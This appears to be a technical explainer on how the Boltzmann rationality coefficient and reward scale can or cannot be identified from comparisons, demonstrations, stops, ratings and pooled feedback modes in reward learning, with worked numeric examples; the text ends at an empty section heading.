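# Human Rationality and Reward Scale: What Can Be Identified from Several Kinds of Feedback

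## What are a rationality coefficient, a reward scale and a feedback mode?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their actions and judgments. The system produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that people prefer. A robot can then use this function to plan for high reward, and a developer can use it to train a language model, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can give feedback by comparing two outcomes, rating one on a scale, demonstrating a task, or stopping a machine partway through a task. Each of these kinds of feedback is called a feedback mode.

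People make mistakes in every feedback mode, so a learning method needs a model of how often they do. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, and a single number, the rationality coefficient β, sets how much more often. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

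### The Boltzmann model

The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). Dividing by the total over everything on offer turns this into a proper probability:

P(i) = exp(β r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β r(j))

Here r(i) is the reward of option i, and the sum runs over the choice set, the options among which the person is choosing.

Take three responses, A, B and C, that a language model has produced for the same question. A person likes A best and C least, and the reward gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit that description. If the person sees the responses two at a time, the model predicts these choices:

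| β | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 99.8% |
| β → ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At β = 0, the person ignores reward and chooses at random. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, split equally among any options that tie for best. Between these extremes, mistakes are most common when the options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which uses the model for human annotators, describes this pattern as the important feature of human decisions that the model captures, but acknowledges that the model misses others.

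The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves every entry in the table unchanged, and the logarithm of the odds of A against B is β times the gap between their rewards. At β = 1 the log-odds are 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, so the person's error rates reveal that the first gap is twice the second. In the bottom row the person never errs, so their choices reveal the order of the three responses but nothing about the distances between them.

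The reward scale is the overall size of those distances, not their ratios. Rewards of 30, 10 and 0 keep the two-to-one ratio but have ten times the scale. Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a textbook on models of choice, that utility, the economists' counterpart of reward, "has no natural level or scale". A system that only has to pick the best of A, B and C can ignore the scale. The scale matters in practice when someone trains a separate reward model on each feedback mode and then adds the results together. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this practice leaves open how to reconcile the scales.

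Economists call the formula the logit model. They often write μ for the coefficient and use β for the weights in the utility function. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "temperature" for 1/β, where β is the rationality coefficient.

### Where the noise comes from

Train (2009), in *Logit*, traces the formula to Luce, who derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone. Marley later showed that a particular distribution of random noise in people's utilities produces the formula, and in 1974 McFadden proved the converse, that the formula implies noise with that distribution. Deriving the formula from noise in this way, an approach called random utility, gives β a concrete meaning.

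Suppose the person perceives each option's reward with a random error and picks the option whose perceived reward is highest. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel (or extreme value) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. Each error has variance π²/(6β²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28/β. This makes β an inverse measure of noise, since doubling it halves the standard deviation. At β = 1, the standard deviation is larger than the one-unit gap between B and C, and the person picks C over B 27% of the time.

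Bierlaire gets from this noise to the formula by way of the two-option case. A beats B whenever the error on B exceeds the error on A by less than r(A) − r(B). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors with the same β follows a logistic distribution, an S-shaped curve in its cumulative form, and so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options. With more than two, we can compare an option with just the rival that makes the best impression. The highest of several Gumbel impressions is also Gumbel with the same β, and its distribution peaks at (1/β) log Σ exp(β r(j)), summed over the rivals, so the two-option result applies. If the person sees all three responses at once and β = 1, the impression of B's best rival peaks at log(e³ + 1), about 3.05. The person then chooses B 11% of the time, A 84% and C about 4%.

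Train interprets the random term as factors that affect the choice but that the researcher does not observe. Given those factors, the person's choice is fully determined. Reward learning usually treats the same term as human error. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a low β can reflect either gaps in the researcher's knowledge or carelessness by the person.

The Boltzmann distribution can also be derived without hidden impressions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for good enough. They fix the average amount by which a person falls short of the best available reward, then find the distribution of choices that adds the least further information, which is the one with maximum entropy. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. When A, B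 and C are all available, β = 1 means an average shortfall of about 0.35 reward units, compared with 1.67 for random choice. A person who did worse than random would need a negative β, which most work on reward learning rules out from the start.

Pitis uses a derivation closer to Luce's to show how an artificial agent should choose. The central assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, not on the other options in the set. The odds of A against C must then equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. If better options are always more likely to be chosen, only an exponential function of the value difference satisfies this.

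The same assumption is the model's best-known weakness because it fails for options that resemble one another. If we add a near-copy of A to the three responses, with the same reward of 3, the formula at β = 1 cuts B's share from 11% to 6%, though a person who regards the two versions of A as one answer would have no reason to choose B less often. Human errors may also lean in one direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise when some departures are systematic bias, and proposes letting β vary from one comparison to the next.

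### Feedback modes as choices

A comparison is plainly a choice between options, but pressing an off switch is less obviously one. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann model can cover both. For each feedback mode, their formalism, reward-rational choice, needs a choice set and a grounding function. The grounding function maps each option to something that has a reward, typically a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that a robot goes through. For example, switching a robot off has no reward in itself, so the grounding function maps it to the resulting trajectory.

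The choice set may be explicit, as when a person sees two responses side by side, or implicit, as when someone demonstrates a task and the alternatives are all the other ways of doing it. Implicit sets are convenient because nobody has to list them, but Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner never observes the set and may assume the wrong one.

For a comparison between trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂, the likelihood (the probability of the observed feedback under a given reward) is the two-option formula:

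P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))]

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the standard choice in RLHF.

For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues keep the numerator and let the denominator run over every trajectory that the person could have shown:

P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summed over all trajectories ξ′

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next. They instead model the demonstration one step at a time. At each state s, the person chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action and continuing the task. The likelihood of the demonstration is the product of these probabilities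 over its steps. Ghosal and colleagues use "soft" Q-values, which allow for noisy choices later in the task, while Baur and colleagues use Q-values that assume perfect choices from the next step onwards.

Stops leave the most room for disagreement. In the version of Jeon and colleagues the person has two options, to press the button or to do nothing. Pressing it grounds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for the rest of the time, and doing nothing grounds to the trajectory that the robot was going to follow:

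P(off) = exp(β r(halted)) / [exp(β r(halted)) + exp(β r(continued))]

Ghosal and colleagues instead suppose that the person sees the planned trajectory beforehand and picks a stopping time, each with probability proportional to exp(β × the reward collected up to then). This changes the predicted probability of stopping at a given moment. Suppose that a robot's total reward is 0 at the start, 1 after one step and −1 after two, and that standing still earns nothing. At β = 1, a person who decides after the first step whether to intervene stops the robot 88% of the time, while a person who picks one of the three moments in advance picks the one after the first step only 67% of the time.

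For stops, Baur and colleagues replace the choice framework with a model in which the chance of an intervention at each moment rises with the robot's accumulated mistakes. The size of a mistake is the gap in Q-value between the best action and the one taken. A parameter λ sets how unforgiving the supervisor is. It plays a similar role to β, but it is a rate per unit of lost reward and does not describe a choice between two trajectories.

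Ratings need one more element. The person forms a noisy impression of a single outcome, a latent value, and reports the category into which it falls. The boundaries between categories are called cutpoints. If F is the cumulative logistic curve and ψₖ the upper cutpoint of category k, then

P(rating k) = F(β (ψₖ − r)) − F(β (ψₖ₋₁ − r))

Baur and colleagues use this model, known as the ordered logit, with the noise level set to one, so their version has no β. On a three-star scale with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2, response B, which has a reward of 1, would receive one star 38% of the time, two stars 35% and three stars 27%. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.

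Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that as β → ∞, the choice-based modes (comparisons, demonstrations, stops and physical corrections of a robot's movement) all reduce to inequalities in which the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as an alternative.

To learn from several modes at once, Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods, which is valid if the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward is known. Their formula gives each piece its own coefficient, βᵢ, but uses the same reward function for all of them. It makes sense to let β differ by mode because some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others. Steering a robot arm through a task is harder than saying which of two videos looks better, so Ghosal and colleagues expect the demonstration to be noisier. They also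 found that most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every mode, often chosen by rule of thumb.

### What data can and cannot determine

Whether anyone can recover these coefficients from feedback is a question of identification, a term from econometrics. For example, suppose a receipt shows only that a customer paid 12 euros for apples. The customer could have bought three kilos at 4 euros per kilo or two kilos at 6. More copies of the receipt would not help us tell which, but the price tag would.

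Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same distribution of data, as in the example of the two purchases. A parameter is identifiable if no two of its possible values are equivalent. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) tests whether everything that could be known from unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model, would determine the parameter uniquely. Estimation comes after identification. More data will narrow the uncertainty about an identifiable parameter, but no amount will distinguish two equivalent settings.

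A combination of parameters can be identifiable when its parts are not, as on the receipt, where the total is identifiable but the weight and the price are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, give the example of a measurement whose average is the difference between two unknown numbers. The data reveal the difference, but finding the two numbers requires an outside fact, for instance that one is three times the other.

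In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue which reward functions remain indistinguishable under demonstrations and comparisons, even with infinite data. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result, such as the same best course of action. In the Boltzmann formula for a comparison, β and the reward gap appear only as a product, so comparisons alone cannot determine either one separately.

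## Why can one kind of feedback not separate noise from the size of the reward?

A person who chooses response A over response B 88% of the time could be a careful judge of a small difference or a careless judge of a large one. The log-odds of 88% are about 2, and in the Boltzmann model the log-odds equal β times the reward gap. The choices therefore fit a gap of 2 with β = 1, a gap of 0.5 with β = 4, and a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 equally well.

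The same trade-off exists for any number of options. Multiplying every reward by a positive number k and dividing β by k leaves each exponent in the Boltzmann formula unchanged, because (β/k) × k r(i) = β r(i). The choice probabilities therefore stay the same, so the settings (β, r) and (β/k, kr) are observationally equivalent. For example, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C at β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at β = 4, or 30, 10 and 0 at β = 0.1.

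Pitis calls this the β–reward scale duality and concludes that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. The duality also matters in RLHF, where developers train a language model to earn a high learned reward but penalise it for drifting from the original model. Doubling both the reward and the penalty coefficient leaves the best policy unchanged, so tuning the two separately is redundant.

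Observing several people who react to one another does not help either. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies competitive games in which each player makes Boltzmann choices while allowing for the noise in the opponent's play. Multiplying the reward parameters and the temperature by the same k leaves the fit to the observed play unchanged, so an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature recovers rewards of the wrong size.

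### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose a person compares A and B 100 times and chooses A 88 times. The log-likelihood of these answers is 88 log p + 12 log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the person chooses A.

| β | Reward gap | β × gap | Log-likelihood, 100 answers | Log-likelihood, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | −36.7 | −3,669 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −36.7 | −3,669 |
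| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −36.7 | −3,669 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −43.3 | −4,333 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −43.3 | −4,333 |

The last column assumes 8,800 choices of A out of 10,000. If we plot the likelihood over β and the gap, the best-fitting settings form a ridge along the curve where β × gap is about 2. With 100 answers, the log-likelihood is 6.6 higher on the ridge than at settings whose product is 1. With 10,000 answers, it is 663 higher. More data makes the sides of the ridge steeper, but the top stays level because every point along it gives the same p.

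A Bayesian learner, who starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, still gets an estimate of β, but the data never change the relative probability of two points on the ridge, which depends only on the prior. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for a broader model, in which people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others and fall back on default answers. The likelihood is again flat across equivalent explanations, and neither a prior, a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can recover the reward without further restrictions.

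### Demonstrations, stops and ratings

If a demonstration is a choice among whole trajectories, the proof for comparisons applies without change. If the person instead chooses one action at a time, β multiplies Q-values. Multiplying every reward by k multiplies the expected total reward of every course of action by k. The best course of action stays the best and is worth k times as much, so every optimal Q-value is also multiplied by k, and dividing β by k cancels the change.

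*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A demonstrator is heading for a subgoal, and the modeller has to assume some reward for reaching it. A larger assumed reward makes the predicted behaviour more expert, because more of the probability falls on the best actions. The modeller then has to readjust β, but the model has no reference level for doing so.

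Soft Q-values, which allow for noise later in the task, take one more step because β also appears inside them. They satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. Replace r by kr and β by β/k, and try kQ as the solution. The value becomes (k/β) log Σ exp((β/k) × kQ), which is exactly k times the old value, so both sides of the first equation grow by k. The soft Q-values scale like the optimal ones, and the policy (the probability of each action in each state) stays the same.

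*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations require the designer to set β by hand, and suggests estimating it from the demonstrations and the Q-values. The scaling argument limits this approach, because the demonstrations would determine only the product of β and the differences in Q-value. How that product is split between the two would depend on the prior.

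Jeon et al. and Ghosal et al. both model stops as Boltzmann choices, so the original proof covers them. Baur et al. use a strictness parameter λ in place of β. The chance of a stop at a given moment is 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated loss), and the loss grows in proportion to the reward because it is measured in Q-values. If the accumulated loss is 2 and λ is 0.5, the chance is 63%. The chance is the same if the loss is 20 and λ is 0.05, so the pattern of stops cannot distinguish a strict supervisor of trivial mistakes from a lenient supervisor of serious ones.

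For ratings, the cutpoints have to be rescaled along with the reward. The probability of each category depends on β(ψₖ − r), which stays the same if the reward and the cutpoints are multiplied by the same positive constant and β is divided by it. On the three-star scale, a reward of 10 with cutpoints at 5 and 20 and β = 0.1 gives the same probabilities as a reward of 1 with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2 and β = 1. Baur and colleagues set the noise level to one, a convention that selects one of these equivalent settings. If a researcher knew the cutpoints in units of reward, the scale would be fixed and β would become identifiable.

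### What survives

We can still recover the order of the rewards, because with a positive β the person chooses the better of two options more than half the time. We can also recover the ratios between reward differences, because β multiplies every difference equally and cancels when we divide one log-odds by another.

For many purposes, the ratio of two reward coefficients is enough. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives the example of the value of travel time. Suppose a traveller's fitted reward falls by 0.1 per minute and 0.25 per euro. The traveller would pay 0.40 euros to save a minute, or 24 euros an hour, and doubling both coefficients would not change this value. According to the review, the ratio has this meaning only if the unobserved influences on the choice are unrelated to time and cost.

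The ratios depend on the shape of the noise. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, choice rates of 88% for A over B and 73% for B over C would imply reward gaps in a ratio of 1.91 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. As Pitis points out, consistency requirements do not force the exponential form when people choose between only two options, but data on choices between A and C can test it. The normal model predicts that A beats C 96.4% of the time and the Boltzmann model predicts 95.3%, so enough comparisons would distinguish the two models.

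The ratios also depend on β being the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if each pair can have its own multiplier, any rewards in the right order fit the data. If the default answers can also be chosen freely, any rewards fit, even in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. With unlimited data and a known β, Boltzmann comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition (a step from one state to the next by a particular action). Error-free comparisons of the same stretches never determine the scale, and often leave more than the scale undetermined, because they reveal only the order of the stretches. If β is unknown, the noisy comparisons don't determine the scale either, but they still determine the ratios between rewards.

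Two of their other theorems imply that if the person compares only complete trajectories from the starting states, Boltzmann choices with an unknown β leave the same ambiguity as error-free choices between lotteries over those trajectories. Economists have long used choices between lotteries to measure utility, and these choices also don't determine its unit.

### What an unknown β adds for demonstrations

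Demonstrations leave some ambiguity about the reward even when β is known. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann policy with known β determines the reward up to two kinds of change, if the learner knows how the environment works and how the person discounts later rewards. This holds for both optimal and soft Q-values.

One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, without discounting, a robot might earn 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and lose 5 whenever it leaves. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choices.

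The other change redistributes reward over the possible next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same expected value as rewards of 2 and 2. A person who chooses by expected reward will act the same way in both cases.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). It adds that when the reward depends only on the state, the ambiguity can shrink to an additive constant, depending on how actions move the person between states. Economists face further unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a model with a noise level of one, so the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their Q-values. Even then, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, the discount factor and the person's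 beliefs about the consequences of actions without further restrictions.

An unknown β adds exactly one more change, multiplication of the reward by a positive constant. Suppose that reward R at β and reward R′ at β′ produce the same policy. By the scaling rule, R′ at β′ is equivalent to (β′/β)R′ at β. R and (β′/β)R′ therefore produce the same policy at the same coefficient, so by the theorem they can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

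Despite this extra ambiguity, a learner with unlimited Boltzmann demonstrations ranks every policy in the environment correctly even if it assumes the wrong β. This is because two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model for which they can guarantee a correct ranking.

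The guarantee does not extend to an environment with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Shaping and redistribution can change the best policy there, so the learned reward can lead to the wrong policy even if β was right. Scaling does not cause this problem, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies in any environment.

### An apparent exception

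The scaling proof for soft Q-values relies on a factor of 1/β that is easy to overlook. The value of a state can also be written as

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + (1/β) H(π)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a, and the entropy H(π) measures how unpredictable the choice is. Pitis interprets the second term as an option premium, the value of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. In the version printed by Ghosal and colleagues, the entropy term has no 1/β:

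V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + H(π)

If we multiply the rewards by k and divide β by k, the entropy no longer grows with the rewards, and the symmetry breaks. A two-step task shows this. A person enters one of two rooms and then steps on a tile. Room 1 has one grey tile, and Room 2 has one grey tile and one gold tile. Stepping on grey gives a reward of 0, stepping on gold gives g, and entering a room gives no reward. Rewards are not discounted.

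Suppose that in Room 2 the person chooses gold with probability 0.881, so βg = 2 and the entropy of the choice is 0.365. Room 1 is worth 0, so the log-odds of entering Room 2 are β times Room 2's value. The expected reward contributes 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 to these log-odds. If the entropy is multiplied by 1/β in Room 2's value, the log-odds are 1.762 + 0.365 = 2.127. Without that factor, they are 1.762 + 0.365β.

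| β | Reward for gold | Enters Room 2, with 1/β | Enters Room 2, without 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 89.3% | 96.2% |

Under the printed recursion, a person who enters Room 2 96.2% of the time must have β = 4, and gold must be worth 0.5. Demonstrations alone now identify β, but only by functional form, which means that the exact shape of the equation, rather than outside information, determines β. The equation sets the missing unit of reward because a choice between two equally good options always adds 0.69 to the value of a state, whether the rewards are in cents or euros.

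The paper's appendix does not settle whether the missing factor is a misprint, because it refers to "soft-optimal" policies without restating the recursion. Ghosal and colleagues fit β to feedback about rewards they already know, so their estimates of β do not depend on this form of identification. They also normalise the reward vectors in their grid-world experiments to length 1.

There is little reason to trust an estimate of β that depends on the printed recursion, because the choice probabilities that maximise the printed value are proportional to exp(Q), which matches the Boltzmann policy only at β = 1. β also stops being identifiable if the reward is flexible enough. For example, if entering Room 2 might carry its own bonus, then β = 1, a gold reward of 2 and a bonus of 1.10 reproduce the behaviour of the person with β = 4. When every action in every state can have its own reward, some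 reward function fits the demonstrations at any positive β.

Even with the tile rewards restricted as in the example, the estimate of β depends on how the person plans. Suppose people follow the version with 1/β, but the learner uses the printed one. They then enter Room 2 89.3% of the time, and the learner estimates β as 1. If people instead plan as though they will always choose the best tile, they enter Room 2 88.1% of the time and the estimate is 0.65. If they allow for their own mistakes but place no value on having a choice, they enter it 85.3% of the time, and the estimate of β falls towards zero while the estimated reward for gold grows without limit. In all three cases, changing the true β, for example from 0.1 to 4, does not change the estimate as long as βg stays at 2.

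## Does pooling several modes reveal how noisy each one is?

Pooling reveals how noisy the modes are relative to one another, but not how noisy any of them is in absolute terms. Suppose people compare A with B and B with C as before, with log-odds of 2 and 1. The developer also shows people the same pairs during ordinary use and records which response they click.

| Pair | Comparisons | Log-odds | Clicks | Log-odds | Ratio of log-odds |
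|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 2 | 62% | 0.5 | 4 |
| B over C | 73% | 1 | 56% | 0.25 | 4 |

Neither mode determines β by itself, but if both reflect the same rewards, the reward gap between A and B is the same unknown number in both. Dividing the log-odds for comparisons by the log-odds for clicks cancels this gap and leaves the ratio of the two rationality coefficients, which is 4. The Gumbel errors in clicks therefore have four times the standard deviation of those in comparisons, whatever the unit of reward.

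### Why the ratios are identifiable

If people express one reward through M modes, each with its own β, then the M − 1 ratios of the coefficients are identifiable and their common level is not. To prove this, measure every reward relative to a reference option, which removes the additive constant. Let R(x) be the reward of option x measured in this way, and let βₘ be the coefficient of mode m. Unlimited data from mode m determine the product

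θₘ(x) = βₘ R(x)

for the options that the mode covers. If modes 1 and m both cover an option with R(x) ≠ 0, we can divide:

θₘ(x) / θ₁(x) = βₘ / β₁

The data determine everything on the left, so the ratio on the right is identifiable. Repeating the step for modes 2 to M gives M − 1 ratios. The common level of the βₘ is not identifiable because multiplying R by k and dividing every βₘ by k leaves every product βₘR unchanged.

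*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to estimate the rationality ratios of several human trainers who share the same utilities, without any calibration data. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves it for language-model judges that compare other models' answers. The proof starts from two settings of the scores and coefficients that predict the same choices. For each judge taken alone, the second set of scores must be a stretched and shifted copy of the first. Because all the judges share the same scores, the stretch must be the same for every judge, provided that at least two of the scores differ. Every coefficient then changes by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same.

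A normalisation has to set the overall level of the coefficients. Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the coefficients sum to zero, which in the example gives β = 2 for comparisons, β = 0.5 for clicks, and reward gaps of 1 and 0.5. Setting β = 1 for comparisons instead gives β = 0.25 for clicks and reward gaps of 2 and 1, which describes the same behaviour.

Coefficients are hard to compare between studies. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model kimi-k2-thinking-turbo has a coefficient of 1.82 in a panel of 20 judges and 3.51 in a panel of eight, six of which the researchers had classed as lower-quality. Differences in the data may explain part of the change. But the logarithms of the coefficients sum to zero in each panel, so adding weak judges raises the coefficients of the strong ones even if no judge behaves differently.

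A learner needs only the ratios to weight the modes correctly. In the joint likelihood of Jeon and colleagues, we can fix one coefficient by convention and use the ratios to set the others. For the pair A and B, one comparison then carries roughly as much statistical information about the reward gap as seven clicks.

### What the result requires

The modes must reflect the same reward up to a positive constant factor. If the reward behind one mode is a multiple of the reward behind another, the ratio of their rationality coefficients includes that multiple. This is one reason a difference in fitted rationality is not always a difference in noise.

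The reward must also differ between options. If A, B and C were equally good, people would choose at random in every mode whatever their β, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

The signs of the coefficients also need a convention. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019), which gives each user an accuracy parameter, points out that reversing all the scores is equivalent to making a user's accuracy negative. If people clicked on C more than B and on B more than A, the data would show that clicks and comparisons rank the options in opposite orders, but not which order is reversed. Assuming that β is positive in one mode settles this.

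#### Links between the modes

Even within one mode, the comparisons have to connect the options. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to the graph of who was compared with whom, and requires that graph to be connected. With several modes, something must also link the modes. If people compare only A with B and click only on B or C, the log-odds of 2 and 0.25 belong to different reward gaps, so any positive ratio of the two modes' coefficients fits.

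Shared reward parameters can link modes that have no options in common. Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of speed and safety, with the same weights everywhere. People compare its trajectories in a kitchen and stop it in a corridor. If speed and safety vary separately in both places, each mode determines its own β times each weight. Dividing one mode's values by the other's cancels the weights and leaves the ratio of the two βs.

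*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) uses a less direct link. It first recovers the utility differences between pairs of actions, each up to its own unknown scale. The difference between a and c must equal the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, which relates the scales to one another.

The same idea works for feedback modes. Suppose that comparisons cover only A against B, clicks cover only B against C, and votes cover only A against C. For one question, the log-odds are 2, 0.25 and 1.5. Let u be the coefficient for comparisons divided by the one for clicks, and v the coefficient for comparisons divided by the one for votes. Then

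2 + 0.25u = 1.5v

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Now suppose that another question, with different rewards but the same three coefficients, gives log-odds of 1, 0.75 and 2. This adds

1 + 0.75u = 2v

The solution is u = 4 and v = 2, although no two modes covered the same pair. A second question would not have helped if its log-odds had all been proportional to those of the first.

#### The right likelihood for each mode

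The division also assumes that each mode's likelihood is correct. A common error is leaving out a bias towards a particular position. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models each language-model judge with a sensitivity to the shared preference, which plays the role of β, and a separate tendency to favour the candidate labelled A.

Suppose that clicks have such a tendency towards the response on the left, which adds 0.25 to its log-odds, and that the better response is always on the left. The log-odds for clicks rise from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.5, and the ratios fall from 4 in both cases to 2.7 and 2. A model that includes the bias still recovers the true ratio. If we plot the log-odds for clicks against those for comparisons, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.25, the inverse of the true ratio, and its intercept is the bias.

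The developer could also remove the bias by showing each pair in both orders. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average each judge's probabilities over the two orders before estimating anything else.

The shape of the noise matters less in this example. If the errors in both modes were normal instead of Gumbel, the same choice rates would imply ratios of 3.8 and 3.9.

Rounding the answers can destroy the information. If a judge reports a probability and the analyst keeps only the preferred option, 88% and 62% both become "A". Qian and colleagues warn that a judge's scale is uninformative in such models, and also when there is only one judge. Xu and colleagues also use yes-or-no verdicts, but in their model each verdict is a random draw, so the analyst can still recover the log-odds from the frequency of errors over many verdicts.

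A mode's β can vary between questions. In an extension of their theorem, Xu and colleagues let each judge's coefficient rise or fall with the length of the question. The coefficients remain identifiable up to one common scale if the data include questions of at least two lengths and the scores do not depend on length. Letting the coefficients vary only with length is much more restrictive than giving every pair its own multiplier.

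The ratios are identifiable even if errors in different modes are not independent, because each mode determines its own product separately. But dependence affects the joint likelihood and the precision of the estimates.

### Checking whether the modes share a reward

Suppose that people click on B over C 68% of the time instead of 56%. The log-odds for clicks are then 0.5 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, so the ratios of comparison log-odds to click log-odds are 4 and 1.3. Judging by the comparisons, the reward gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but judging by the clicks, it is only two-thirds as large. No common reward with one coefficient per mode can produce both patterns.

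A learner that assumes a common reward will still return an answer. With equal numbers of answers in all four cells, the maximum-likelihood ratio is about 2.6, which matches neither pair:

| Pair | Comparisons, observed | Comparisons, fitted | Clicks, observed | Clicks, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 86% | 62% | 67% |
| B over C | 73% | 76% | 68% | 61% |

Economists have long applied likelihood-ratio tests to real pooled data. Here, with 200 answers in each cell, the test gives a statistic of about 7.7, above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so it rejects the hypothesis of a common reward. Adding a constant bias towards one position would not fix the model, because the line through the two points now slopes downwards, which would require a negative β for clicks.

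The number of such checks grows with the number of reward weights. Suppose that the reward has d weights and that each of M modes determines all d products of its β with a weight. Together the modes determine Md numbers. A common reward has d weights and M coefficients, less one for the missing unit, so it can adjust only d + M − 1 numbers. The difference is the number of testable restrictions:

Md − (d + M − 1) = (M − 1)(d − 1)

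Two modes and two reward gaps give one restriction, that the two ratios be equal. Three modes and five weights give eight. With only one reward difference (d = 1), there are none. A ratio of 4 from A and B alone is therefore no evidence that the modes share a reward, because any two positive log-odds have some ratio.

Checks within a mode, such as asking people to choose between A and C, are separate from this count. For clicks in the original example, the Boltzmann model predicts that A beats C 68% of the time. A different result would suggest a problem with the likelihood for clicks, not a difference between modes. Qian and colleagues found that language-model judges often fail a weaker check by preferring one text to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The noise level estimated for each judge correlated strongly with an independent measure of how often it did this.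 These estimates therefore seem to reflect both random error and inconsistency that the Boltzmann model does not describe.

The ratios can also be checked against new data. Xu and colleagues estimated coefficients for the same 20 judges on two sets of comparisons, MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, and found a strong positive correlation between the two sets of estimates. But some ratios changed a lot. The coefficient of kimi-k2-thinking-turbo was about 20 times that of Llama-4-Scout on MT-Bench, but only 2.8 times on UltraFeedback. The MT-Bench questions may have been harder for Llama-4-Scout to judge, but the difference may also reflect sampling error, because its coefficient there was only 0.09 and ratios with such a small denominator are very sensitive to that error.

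### How precise the estimates are

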